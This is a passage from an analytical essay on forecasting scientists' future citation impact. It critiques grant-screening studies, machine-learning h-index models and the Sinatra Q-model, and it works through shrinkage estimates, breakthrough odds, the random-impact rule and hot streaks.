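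The dates of the citation counts cause errors in both directions. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin exported all the citations in early September 2026, when a paper from January 2025 had been out for about 20 months and one from December for about nine. Counts this early are noisy, which probably makes persistence look weaker than it is. But the scores for 2022 to 2024 include citations from 2025 and 2026, some presumably from the researchers' own later papers. A forecaster at the end of 2024 would not have had those citations, so the 66% isn't the success rate a real forecast would have achieved.

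### Grant winners on the same scale

Sajindra and Ó Colgáin then scored people whom expert panels had chosen for funding. They looked up 352 winners of Frontiers for the Future grants from Research Ireland, the national funder, and 110 researchers in Ireland with grants from the European Research Council (ERC). All had won their grants between 2020 and 2025.

The median Frontiers winner scored zero in every year from 2022 to 2025, and 32% to 36% of active winners scored above zero in any one year. ERC winners did somewhat better. In science and engineering, 33% to 50% of those with Starting or Consolidator grants, which go to earlier-career researchers, scored above zero in a given year. Holders of Advanced grants, which go to established researchers, had a median above zero in three of the four years, but no more than 15 of them were active in any year.

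From this, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that peer review and citation records identify substantially different people. They recommend screening applicants by citation record before panels review the proposals. Part of their argument is that the median grant winner scores lower than the median researcher in their ranking. But each year's ranking includes only people who scored that year, so its median must be above zero, while the group of winners includes everyone who was active, even those who didn't score.

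A fairer comparison, using their own figures, is between active Frontiers winners and active researchers who had scored at least once in the previous three years. In 2025, 36% of each group scored. The panels, which in Ireland make limited use of citation data, chose people who did as well that year as a group selected for its highly cited papers. Grant winners probably publish more than most researchers, which would help them, but the result doesn't look much like a failure of peer review.

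Neither comparison really tests the panels' judgement, because nobody scored the rejected applicants. The analysis also pools years before and after the award. A 2025 winner's 2022 score is part of the record the panel could have considered, while a 2020 winner's 2022 score may reflect work the grant paid for.

Measuring success by citations limits the conclusion further. Panels also judge rigour, originality and feasibility, and in the UK data on individual articles described earlier, expert quality scores correlate with citations at 0.5 at best. In a bell-curve model with that correlation, only about a third of the top tenth by quality would also be in the top tenth by citations. A sound method for selecting on quality would therefore choose largely different people from a sound method for selecting on citations. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin accept that quality and citations aren't equivalent.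 They show that a funder who wants more citations could probably get them by selecting on past citations, but this is weak evidence about whether the panels chose good science.

Screening would also exclude many researchers who would later succeed. More than 3,700 researchers scored in each year, but only 1,710 of those who scored in 2025 had scored in any of the previous three years, so more than half would have failed even the mildest screen. Many were probably students or newcomers to Ireland who wouldn't have applied for a large grant, but a funder should check how many were eligible before adopting such a rule.

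### Adding institutions, co-authors and journals

A CV also shows where applicants have worked, who they have published with and in which journals. In *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo (2023) studied the 100 researchers with the highest h-index in each of eight fields, from genetics to philosophy of science. In the first five years of their careers, 47% had worked at one of the world's top 25 universities, 77% had published in one of their field's top five journals, and 27% had written a paper with another of their field's top 100.

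The 47% is striking because Krauss and colleagues estimate that those 25 universities employ only 0.6% of the world's researchers. But it is a backward share. Unlike the share for equal-sized deciles, it can't be turned into a forecast, because the sample contains nobody who started at a top university and never became prominent.

They did test a forecast within the group, predicting which quarter each person's h-index would fall in 20 years after their first paper. Their model, which used the early-career factors, gender and location, correctly placed 40% of the people in the lowest quarter and 38% of those in the highest, where guessing would give 25%. The h-index after five years alone predicted better. A panel already has the h-index, so it needs to know how much the other factors add to it, and comparing the two separate models can't show that.

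The most useful factor in the model was having written a paper with another prominent researcher, but Krauss and colleagues identified the prominent researchers from data collected in 2021. A panel in the 1990s could not have known which of an applicant's young co-authors would later become prominent. The university and journal rankings also date from 2021, so the model used information that no real panel would have had.

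Zuo and Zhao (2021), in *Understanding and predicting future research impact at different career stages*, better tested co-authors as a predictor because they counted only citations to papers not yet written at the time of the forecast. They followed 2,110 researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computing, and analysed them separately at 3, 5 and 10 years after the first paper. Excluding citations to existing papers made a large difference, because ten years on, papers from a researcher's first three years still accounted for about 40% of their citations, and papers from the first five years for about 50%.

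For researchers three or five years into their careers, having co-authors with a higher h-index was associated with more citations to future papers, even after adjusting for the researcher's own h-index. The number of co-authors made no significant difference. At ten years, only the h-index of recent co-authors mattered, not that of long-standing collaborators. Zuo and Zhao also measured how often researchers link groups that would otherwise be unconnected. For the youngest researchers, scoring one standard deviation higher on this measure was associated with 0.045 standard deviations more citations over five years and 0.074 over nine. Differences this small would rarely change a panel's choice between two researchers.

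Dong and colleagues, by contrast, did not find that co-authors' h-indices helped predict which papers would raise an author's h-index. Zuo and Zhao point out that Dong's study covered only authors with an h-index of at least 10, who may have less to gain from a famous collaborator. Even where the link exists, it doesn't show that the collaborator caused the later citations, since eminent researchers can choose the most promising juniors to work with.

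The evidence on university prestige is weaker still. Laurance, Useche and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Publication Success for Biologists*, found that biologists' publications before finishing their doctorates were the strongest correlate of their publication success ten years later. Once they accounted for early publishing, gender and language, university prestige made almost no difference. They measured papers, not citations, so prestige might still affect how many people read the work.

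Authorship position may be more informative than the h-index, but the best-looking result comes from a tiny sample. Von Bartheld, Houmanfar and Candido (2015), in *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research*, studied 40 junior researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno. They defined success as winning outside funding and publishing at least one paper a year as senior author. Of the 14 people with more than six first-author papers in the previous ten years, 13 succeeded, compared with about 4% of the rest. The h-index barely differed between those who succeeded (12.0) and those who did not (10.7). But the cut-off of six papers came from the same 40 people at one university, so it probably won't work nearly as well in other departments.

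### Machine-learning forecasts

The formulas from 2012 added up a few weighted inputs. *Learning to Predict Citation-Based Impact Measures* (Weihs and Etzioni, 2017) showed that non-linear methods, which can let the weight of one input depend on another, predicted citation measures better. *Investigating the contribution of author- and publication-specific features to scholars' h-index prediction* (Momeni, Mayr and Dietze, 2022) reports that the 2017 model reached an R² of 0.93 for the h-index, and that models of this kind exceed 0.90 only in the first year ahead. For someone ten years into a career, the correlation built into a running total already gives an R² of 0.91 at one year. The gain over simpler methods may be real, but that correlation would produce most of the 0.93 by itself.

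Momeni and colleagues trained a model on the records of 1.8 million authors up to 2008 to predict their h-index in each year from 2009 to 2018. They gave it each author's h-index and citations per paper, along with information on co-authors, journals, field, country, gender and moves abroad. The table gives the model's typical error, in h-index points, for researchers who published their first paper between 2005 and 2008.

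| Inputs | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| h-index and citations per paper only | 0.67 | 5.46 |
| Everything except those two | 0.94 | 4.93 |
| Everything | 0.60 | 4.81 |

The young researchers' own citation records are the most useful input for one-year forecasts. For ten-year forecasts, they are less accurate than all the other inputs combined, and adding them to those inputs cuts the error by only 0.12 points. This fits the view that three or four years of citations are of little use for predicting a career. But the other inputs don't help much either, since using everything cuts the ten-year error by just 12% compared with the citation records alone. The co-author measures account for a small part of that reduction, as the error rises from 4.81 to 4.99 without them. Gender made almost no difference.

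Errors for a real applicant would probably be larger than these. Momeni and colleagues included only authors whose publishing careers lasted at least five years, which excludes anyone who began in 2007 and soon stopped publishing. They also rated journals using data up to 2015, seven years after the forecast date.

Researchers tested most of these models by cross-validation, in which they divide the people in the sample into, say, ten groups, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested it on every group. This detects a model that predicts well only for the people it was fitted to. It doesn't show whether the model will work in later years, when citation habits may have changed, because the people used for fitting and testing come from the same period.

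Some recent models use later data, but they forecast something else. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) predicts who gets a faculty post. It uses yearly snapshots of who published with whom between 2010 and 2020, and tests on later years than those it trains on. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) predicts the citations of individual computer science papers over five years. It trains on papers published between 2010 and 2018 and tests on papers from 2020. Even with this split, the model trains on data that didn't exist in 2020, such as the five-year citation counts of papers from 2018.

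| Model | What it predicts | New papers only? | Tested on a later period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss and colleagues | A researcher's h-index | No | No |
| Zuo and Zhao | Citations to a researcher's future papers | Yes | No |
| Momeni and colleagues | A researcher's h-index | No | No |
| *Forecasting Faculty Placement* | Faculty posts | Does not apply | Yes |
| *From Newborn to Impact* | Citations to one paper | Yes | Yes |

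None of these models both predicts citations to a researcher's future papers and passes a test on a later period. The test on old records suggested earlier, which starts from the end of 2016, would check such predictions on a later period if the forecaster fitted the model only to data available by then. For example, the forecaster could fit the model to records as they stood at the end of 2008 and to the citations that papers from 2009 to 2013 received in the three years after their year of publication.

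The inputs also have to be limited to what was known on the forecast date. *GitScholar* (2026), which predicts how many citations new papers will have after one year, counts each author's earlier papers and their citations as of the day the new paper came out. A model for hiring should apply the same cutoff to data on co-authors, journals and universities. It should also have to rank people better than past productivity combined with citations per paper, which a panel can work out from a CV and a citation database.

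## Deciding how much weight a record deserves

Ana's and Ben's averages come from only ten papers each. With equally good work but different luck with readers, either average could have been much higher or lower. How much a panel should trust these averages therefore depends on how much of the variation in citations is luck.

### Splitting citations into Q and luck

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, proposed that a paper's citations ten years after publication are the product of two numbers:

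citations after ten years = Q × p.

Each scientist has a Q that stays the same for the whole career. The other number, p, is a project's random potential, drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. A scientist with twice a colleague's Q gets twice the citations from a project with the same p. Only ratios between Q values are meaningful, because doubling every Q and halving every p would leave all the citation counts unchanged.

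The main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. Only citations from other papers in those journals counted. A simpler model, in which physicists differ in how much they write but not in how well cited their papers tend to be, didn't fit these careers. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that Sinatra and colleagues calculated the simpler model's curve incorrectly in one of the comparisons, which made its fit look worse than it was. When he calculated the curve both ways on simulated data, the model with Q still fitted better, but by much less.

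Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Q + log p. Log Q and log p were uncorrelated in the fit, so the variance of log citations is the sum of their variances, 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p. Q therefore accounts for 0.21 / 1.14, or 18%, of the variance in the log citations of single papers. A scientist at the 90th percentile for Q gets about 1.8 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, while a paper at the 90th percentile for luck (p) gets about 3.4 times as many as the median paper.

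These variances come from the matrix in the article's main text. A figure caption gives 0.46 for Q and labels it with the symbol for variance, but 0.46² is 0.21, the matrix's value, so the captions appear to give standard deviations. Treating them as variances would make Q's share 33%.

### The shrinkage weight

Suppose a scientist has n papers. The average of their log citations is log Q plus the average of n random draws, and averaging cuts the variance due to luck to 0.93/n. Among scientists with n papers each, the averages therefore have a variance of 0.21 + 0.93/n, of which only 0.21 comes from lasting differences. The best estimate of a scientist's level keeps that share of the distance between their average and the group's:

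weight = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n) = n / (n + 0.93/0.21) = n / (n + 4.4).

This is *shrinkage*, which pulls a scientist's average towards the group's, more strongly when the record is short. Here the group average has the same weight as 4.4 of the scientist's own papers.

| Papers in the record | Weight on the record | Typical error in the estimate of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | a factor of 1.37 |
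| 10 | 0.69 | a factor of 1.29 |
| 20 | 0.82 | a factor of 1.22 |
| 50 | 0.92 | a factor of 1.14 |

Sinatra and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that the error in Q falls below 10% after 20 papers. Their own variances don't seem to support this, though they may have defined the error differently. With 20 papers, luck alone gives the average log a standard error of √(0.93/20), or about 22%, and reducing it to 10% takes 93 papers. The table is closer to an earlier statistical analysis, *A Quantitative Analysis of Measures of Quality in Science*, in which Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup concluded that judging long-term performance with usefully small uncertainty takes about 50 papers, even with the best citation measures.

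We can roughly apply this to Ana and Ben by assuming that their field has the same variances as physics and treating their present citations as ten-year counts. We also add one to every count, because zero has no logarithm. Ben's typical paper then has 1.6 times as many citations as Ana's. With a weight of 0.69 on each record, the estimated ratio of their Q values shrinks to 1.4. There is about an 82% chance that Ben's true Q is higher than Ana's, but only about a 59% chance that his next paper gets more citations than hers.

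As with the average percentile, Ana's biggest paper has little effect on this result. If it had 13 citations instead of 130, her estimated Q would fall by 14%, so Q mostly measures her ordinary papers.

### One new paper or twenty

The same variances determine how well a record can forecast the citations of future papers. A record of n papers explains n / (n + 4.4) of the variance in log Q, and log Q explains m / (m + 4.4) of the variance in the average log citations of m new papers. The product is the R² of the forecast. For a 20-paper record, R² is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 for one new paper and 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67 for the average of 20 new papers.

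| Papers in the record | R² for one new paper | R² for the average of 5 | R² for the average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

These figures were calculated from the fitted model rather than measured by forecasting real papers. They assume that Q never changes and that the model describes luck correctly. Even under those assumptions, a record of unlimited length could explain only 18% of the variance for one new paper.

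A forecaster who knows a researcher's 20-paper record has an 80% chance of predicting the next paper's citations to within a factor of 3.5. With only the group average, the factor would be 3.9, so the record hardly helps. It helps more in forecasting the average of 20 new papers, where it reduces the factor from 1.9 to 1.45. That average is of the logarithms of citation counts, however. The total number of citations depends much more on one or two highly cited papers and is harder to forecast.

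Other fits of the same model give quite different constants. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, fitted it to 20,040 scientists from many disciplines. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted it separately to each of 28 kinds of career, including physicists, film directors and hip-hop artists. (Their table labels its values as standard deviations, but the values reproduce the shares of luck they report only if they are variances.)

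| Fit | Variance of log p | Variance of log Q | Constant in the weight | Weight at 10 papers | R² for one new paper from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinatra and colleagues, physicists | 0.93 | 0.21 | 4.4 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Liu and colleagues, all disciplines | 1.67 | 0.56 | 3.0 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Janosov and colleagues, physicists | 0.454 | 0.383 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

Some of the extra variance in Q that Liu and colleagues found may come from mixing disciplines with different citation habits. The gap between the two fits for physicists is harder to explain. Janosov and colleagues used Web of Science data instead of citations within one family of journals, but that doesn't obviously explain why their R² for a single paper is nearly three times as high. Their results are also unusually uniform, with luck accounting for 51% to 56% of the variance in fields from hip-hop to astronomy. That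 could be a general fact about creative work, or the fitting method may produce similar estimates for every field. Psychology appears in their table but not among the 28 careers, and its values would put luck at 73%. Because these estimates differ so much, a panel should check any constant it borrows from them against records from its own field.

### Four in twenty or three in six

Panels often count top-decile papers instead of averaging logarithms, but short records cause the same problem. Suppose applicant A has 4 top-decile papers out of 20, and applicant B has 3 out of 6. Their raw shares are 20% and 50%, but B's is based on very few papers.

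To shrink the shares, the panel needs a *prior*, which is its estimate before it looks at the applicant's own papers. Suppose similar researchers average 10%, and the panel gives that average the weight of 20 papers, a strength chosen only for illustration. This amounts to adding 20 imaginary papers to each record, two of them in the top decile:

A: (4 + 2) / (20 + 20) = 15%

B: (3 + 2) / (6 + 20) = 19%.

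B is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 30 percentage points to four. With one fewer top-decile paper, B would be at 15.4%, practically level with A.

To find the chance of at least one top-decile paper in the next five, the panel first works out the chance of none. A's first new paper misses the top decile with probability 34/40. If it does, the panel has one more miss to count, so the chance that the second also misses is 35/41, and so on:

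34/40 × 35/41 × 36/42 × 37/43 × 38/44 = 0.46.

A's chance of at least one is therefore 54%. The same calculation for B, starting at 21/26, gives 63%. Treating 15% and 19% as exact would give 56% and 66%, which are slightly too high because the true shares are uncertain.

The result depends on the strength of the prior:

| Weight of the prior, in papers | A's estimated share | B's estimated share | A's chance of at least one in five | B's chance of at least one in five |
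|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 32% | 60% | 80% |
| 20 | 15% | 19% | 54% | 63% |
| 50 | 13% | 14% | 49% | 52% |
| 100 | 12% | 12% | 46% | 47% |

B looks much better than A with a weak prior, but a strong prior makes the two almost equal and leaves both only slightly above the group average. B never falls behind A, however strong the prior, because an average researcher would have 0.6 top-decile papers out of 6 and 2 out of 20, so B's 3 papers exceed the average by 2.4 and A's 4 exceed it by 2.

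However, the choice of comparison group can reverse the order. If similar researchers in A's specialty average 20%, A's estimate with the 20-paper prior is (4 + 4) / 40, or 20%, just above B's. The panel would have to decide whether the specialty's higher average reflects better work or only more citations. If it reflects only more citations, the panel should count how many of A's papers are in the specialty's top decile instead of giving A a more generous prior.

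### Estimating the prior

A panel can estimate the strength of the prior by checking how much more the shares of comparable researchers vary than chance would produce. Suppose it collects the records of 200 researchers with 20 papers each and an average top-decile share of 10%. If they all had the same underlying rate, chance alone would give their shares a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045, or a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Any further variation suggests lasting differences between the researchers.

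If V is the observed variance, V₀ is the variance from chance and each researcher has n papers, then

weight of the prior in papers = (n − 1) / (V/V₀ − 1) − 1.

An observed standard deviation of 9.3 points gives the prior as much weight as about 20 papers. A standard deviation of 12 points would mean that much of the variation reflects real differences between researchers, and the prior would weigh only as much as 8 papers. At 7.5 points, nearly all the variation would be chance, and the prior would weigh as much as about 75. Because small errors in the observed spread change the prior's weight so much, a panel with only a few dozen comparable records should try several values for that weight.

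The variances that Sinatra and colleagues fitted imply that the prior should carry as much weight as about 13 papers when a panel uses top-decile counts, and 4.4 when it uses log citations. Top-decile counts ignore how far a paper is from the threshold, so a panel needs more papers to learn the same amount about the researcher.

Bibliometricians already use this approach for institutions. *Ranking and mapping of universities and research-focused institutions worldwide* (2012) describes a statistical model that estimates the average chance that a paper is in the top decile and how much institutions differ from that average. The model then gives each institution an estimate between the average and its own raw share. *Mapping the impact of papers on various status groups* (2021) maps the same kind of estimates instead of raw shares because they are more accurate. Individuals need the correction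 more than universities do, since an applicant may have six papers while a university may have thousands.

The prior should come from researchers who resemble the applicants. The 2,887 physicists all had 20-year careers, so their average may be too high for young applicants, some of whom will leave research. The spread may also be wrong, because the variation among people who leave early, or among people a panel has already shortlisted, differs from the variation among these physicists.

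### Testing whether Q is stable

All of this treats Q as constant. Sinatra and colleagues tested that on 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each by calculating Q separately for the first and second halves of each person's papers. For 95.1% of them, the two values differed no more than they might have if the papers had been in random order. *Measures and Mismeasures of Scientific Quality*, an analysis of theorists in high-energy physics, likewise found no sign that citation patterns differed between an author's first 25 papers, first 50 papers and whole record.

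The 95.1% is weak evidence that any particular scientist's Q is constant, because chance alone can produce large differences. With 25 papers in each half, two estimates of the same Q will often differ considerably, and only a difference of more than a factor of about 1.7 would fall outside a 95% range. If a scientist's Q rose by half, the test would miss it about two times in three. The result is stronger evidence that large changes are uncommon in the group, since large changes in many careers would have pushed more than 5% of scientists outside such a range.

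A test on shorter stretches of each career gave less support for a constant Q. About a quarter of the scientists varied more than this would allow, although the excess was never more than 15%.

Liu and colleagues found that a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be in random order. In a career of 50 papers, that raises the chance from 4% to about 6%. A constant Q can't produce this pattern. They explain it with "hot streaks", periods in which a scientist's typical paper is better cited than usual, and their method finds at least one in 90% of scientific careers. The 90% depends on how the method defines a streak, so the comparison with random order is firmer evidence. Streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years. A panel that looks only at the last five years could therefore mistake a streak for a scientist's usual level, or miss it, while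 a comparison of two career halves would average out much of its effect.

### Forecasting the h-index from Q

Sinatra and colleagues also tested how well Q predicts a scientist's h-index. For scientists with at least 100 papers, they estimated Q from the first 20 and forecast the h-index at 40 papers, along with the forecast's standard deviation. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the scientists, and for 81% when they used the first 50 papers to forecast the h-index at 70.

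If the errors followed a normal curve and the stated uncertainty were right, about 95% of the forecasts would be that close. Of the forecasts made from 20 papers, 29% missed, nearly six times the expected 5%. The standard deviations would have to be almost twice as large to include 95% of the outcomes. Perhaps the stated range accounted for luck with citations but not enough for error in Q itself, or some scientists' Q changed. The forecasts may still put scientists in roughly the right order, but a panel couldn't rely on the ranges around them.

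The forecast was also easier than the one a panel has to make. The h-index at 40 papers still counts the 20 papers used to estimate Q, and the forecast took the number of papers as given instead of predicting how fast researchers would publish. Calculating Q also requires ten years of citations for every paper. None of Ana's or Ben's papers is that old, and early counts are noisier, so their records deserve less weight than the formula gives them.

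### Why Q need not be ability

Q measures whatever lasting feature of scientists or their circumstances makes their papers better or worse cited than average, which may not be talent. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as the ability to turn a project into a well-cited paper. But they also say they don't know how it depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected such factors.

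The cause of a high Q matters most to a forecast when the candidate's circumstances are about to change. If the papers are well cited because they come from a famous laboratory, the high Q may not last after a move to a small department, but it probably will if the cause is the candidate's judgement in choosing problems. The citation counts could be identical in both cases. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator had little effect on Q, so it is less likely to depend on a single famous co-author, though it could still depend on a whole laboratory or field.

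Simkin showed that similar patterns can arise without any differences in talent. He simulated 1,000 identical scientists with 25 papers each. Later authors copied references from earlier papers, and were more likely to copy a reference if its author already had many citations. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if citations were independent of the author. A few people can therefore hold a disproportionate share of the top papers without being better than the rest. However, all the simulated papers appeared at the same moment, so the simulation doesn't show that reputation could make early papers predict later ones.

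Software careers offer a comparison with scientific ones. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) followed people who publish packages, which are reusable pieces of code, on GitHub. It measured a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it within five years, relative to projects from the same year and software community. The main analysis covered 14,091 people with at least five projects each.

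To separate lasting differences from temporary momentum, they measured the correlation in impact between a person's projects that were one, two, three or more places apart in the career. Momentum should fade with distance, while a lasting difference should keep even distant projects similar. The correlation levelled off at about 0.25, and a second group of contributors, held back to check the result, gave almost the same value. A stable personal factor thus explained about a quarter of the variance in impact, close to Q's share in the fit by Liu and colleagues.

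Ibrahim and Zaki also report that the stable factor accounts for only about a fifth of the persistence in impact, and momentum for the rest. This figure is much less reliable because it depends on extending the fitted curve back to a distance of zero, where there are no pairs of projects to observe. The curve reaches 1.34 there, which is impossible for a correlation. At every distance they could observe, the stable factor dominated. Its share of persistence was 0.18, 0.35 or 1.00, depending on how they handled a gap in the data.

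They decline to call the stable factor "ability". Other research has found that GitHub users judge contributions partly by the contributor's apparent gender and country, and an established position on the platform can bring a new project users regardless of its quality. The factor combines these influences with skill, and the data can't separate them.

The software data also support giving short records less weight. When Ibrahim and Zaki split each person's projects into two random halves, the correlation between the halves' average impact was 0.29 for people with at least three projects and 0.53 for those with at least ten. The stable factor's share of the variance barely changed, so the correlation rose because longer records measured that factor better. They also compared 421 people's projects from before 2020 with those from 2023 onwards, after generative AI tools for coding had become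 common. They detected no change in the stable share beyond what ageing would produce, but could not rule out a shift of up to about 0.23. A contributor's ranking in the earlier period was only a loose guide to their ranking in the later one, with a correlation of 0.30, though short records explain some of that weakness.

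## Estimating the chance of a breakthrough

A strong record can multiply a researcher's estimated chance of a breakthrough by 20 or more and still leave the breakthrough unlikely, because the chance is tiny to begin with. For the physicists that Sinatra and colleagues studied, a sensible threshold for a breakthrough is 200 citations within ten years of publication. Only 5% of them ever wrote such a paper. (These counts include only citations from other *Physical Review* papers.)

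### The odds for one researcher

The fitted model, in which a paper's citations are the researcher's Q multiplied by the paper's luck, gives the odds directly. For a physicist with average Q, the natural logarithm of a paper's citations averages 1.85, and luck gives it a standard deviation of √0.93, or 0.96. The logarithm of 200 is 5.30, so a paper has to be (5.30 − 1.85) / 0.96 = 3.6 standard deviations luckier than average. On a normal curve, about 1 paper in 5,700 is that lucky. The chance of at least one among 30 independent papers is then

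1 − (1 − 1/5,700)³⁰ = 0.5%.

| Researcher's Q | Luck needed, in standard deviations | Chance for each paper | Chance of at least one in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.6 | 1 in 5,700 | 0.5% |
| One standard deviation above | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.6 | 1 in 230 | 12% |

A physicist two standard deviations above average gets about 2.5 times the usual citations for a typical paper, but has about 25 times the usual chance of reaching 200 citations with any one paper. The normal curve falls so steeply this far from the mean that needing slightly less luck makes a large difference. Yet even this physicist, who has a higher Q than 98% of the others, has an 88% chance of never writing a paper that reaches 200 citations.

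A real panel has to estimate a researcher's Q from their papers. If ten papers average two standard deviations above the norm, shrinkage moves the estimate of Q towards the group average and lowers the estimated chance of a 200-citation paper among the next 30 from 12% to about 7%.

### Forecasting the total but not the names

Suppose 1,000 physicists write 30 papers each, and their Q values vary as they do in the fitted model. About 18 of them should write at least one paper with 200 citations. That number has a standard deviation of about 4 due to chance, so a forecast of 10 to 26 would be right about 95% of the time. With 10,000 physicists, the forecast would be 150 to 202, a much narrower range relative to the expected number.

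| Researcher's Q | Researchers | Expected number with a 200-citation paper |
|---|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations above average | 23 | 4.7 |
| One to two standard deviations above | 136 | 7.5 |
| Everyone else | 841 | 5.4 |

Suppose a forecaster knows every Q exactly and picks the 23 people in the top row. About five of them will write a 200-citation paper. The forecaster will also miss about 13 people in the other two rows who will write one. Each person in those rows has a lower chance, but there are far more of them. A funder supporting all 1,000 could predict fairly well how many will write such a paper, but any one person a department hired would probably not write one.

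### How the tail changes the odds

All these odds depend on the extreme end of the citation curve, where there are few papers to fit. The next table shows the odds under two other assumptions. The first is that the standard deviation of luck is 10% larger. The second is that the curve is lognormal up to 50 citations and then follows a *power law*, in which doubling the citation count divides the share of papers that reach it by four.

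| Researcher's Q | Fitted lognormal | Luck varies 10% more | Power law above 50 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3% |
| One standard deviation above | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| Two standard deviations above | 12% | 23% | 20% |

The three curves are similar for ordinary papers, but their estimates of the average physicist's odds of a breakthrough differ by a factor of six. The researcher's own record can't show which curve is right, because the curves differ most above 50 citations, and an average physicist with 30 papers can expect only half a paper in that range. Percentile scores don't help either, since they barely separate the papers within the top 1%.

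A better check is to count how many comparable researchers passed the threshold. After allowing for differences in output, the fitted values imply that fewer than 3% of the physicists would have a paper with 200 citations, but 5% did. The estimates of 0.5%, 3% and 12% are therefore probably too low. The curves in the article's figures have slightly higher averages and give a result closer to 5%, so small differences in the fit again have a large effect. A forecaster using such a model should scale its odds until the predicted number of breakthroughs matches the number in a real comparison group.

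### More papers, more chances

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that a researcher's hits rise in proportion to their attempts, which is called the *equal-odds rule*. If each paper has the same small chance of being a breakthrough, writing twice as many papers roughly doubles the chance of having one. In the fitted model, going from 30 papers to 60 raises the chance from 0.5% to 1% for a physicist with average Q, and from 12% to 23% for a physicist whose Q is two standard deviations above average.

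Extra papers therefore add many more citations to a researcher's best paper when their work is already well cited. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a physicist with a low Q of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. For a physicist with a very high Q of 10, the best of 100 papers should have about 250. Doubling the number of papers would add about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

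The equal-odds rule works less well for comparisons between people. Physicists who wrote more also tended to have a higher Q, with a correlation of about 0.34 in the fitted model. A physicist one standard deviation above average in output writes about 1.8 times as many papers as usual, but should have about three times as many papers with 200 citations. The rule also doesn't show that writing more will help Ana, because her extra papers may not be as good as the ones she would have written anyway. For example, she could split one study into two papers without adding any ideas.

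### When the biggest paper comes

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. They call this the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper. John Fenn, who won the chemistry prize in 2002, published his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. This is consistent with the rule, because the timing depends on how many papers people write at each stage. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning each physicist's citation counts among that physicist's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed. If physicists did their best work at a particular stage, shuffling would have changed when the most-cited papers appeared, but the timing in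 the shuffled careers was not detectably different from the timing in the real ones (P = 0.70). Someone who writes 10 papers in one decade and 30 in the next is therefore three times as likely to write their most-cited paper in the second decade as in the first.

They also found no rise in citations in the papers leading up to the biggest one, and no lasting improvement after it. The rule held in six other disciplines, and the project's website, *Career Paths*, displays more than 7,000 careers from them. Janosov and colleagues found the same in film, music and books. They also tested whether the positions of film directors, pop musicians and mathematicians in their networks of collaborators could predict their biggest hits. Some people were best connected before their biggest hit and others only afterwards, so network position had little predictive value.

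The rule is about the order of the papers, so it applies before anyone looks at the citation counts. Ana and Ben each have ten papers and should write about nine more in five years. Knowing only that, a panel would give each of them a 9 in 19 chance, or 47%, that their most cited paper is still to come. But Ana's most cited paper so far has 130 citations and Ben's has 18. If their new papers follow the lognormal curve assumed earlier for their field, with a median of 10 citations, Ana has about a 7% chance of beating her current best and Ben has about a 95% chance.

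US professors are an exception to the random-impact rule. Tripodi and colleagues compared the five years before and after tenure and found that the most-cited paper tended to come before tenure. This was still true when they counted only papers on which the professor was the last author, so former supervisors probably don't explain it. Comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system followed the rule. Both the share and the yearly number of professors' papers in the top 5% for their subfield and year fell after tenure. Ibrahim and Zaki found a smaller departure from the rule among software developers, whose biggest hits came slightly early, particularly in long careers. A department hiring on the US tenure track can therefore expect the best paper somewhat sooner than the rule implies, but still can't predict the year.

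### Hot streaks

Liu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2018) found that each of a scientist's three most-cited papers was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of their papers, but the top two were often next to each other. Scientists also had longer runs of papers above their own median citation count than they would have had if their papers were in random order. The study found the same combination of random timing and clustering in the careers of 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors.

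In one model of hot streaks, the logarithm of a paper's citations has one average during a streak and a lower one the rest of the time. Among scientists who had a streak, 68% had only one. The median streak lasted 4.8 years, roughly a fifth of a career, and the most common length was about 3.7 years. Scientists didn't publish more papers than usual during a streak.

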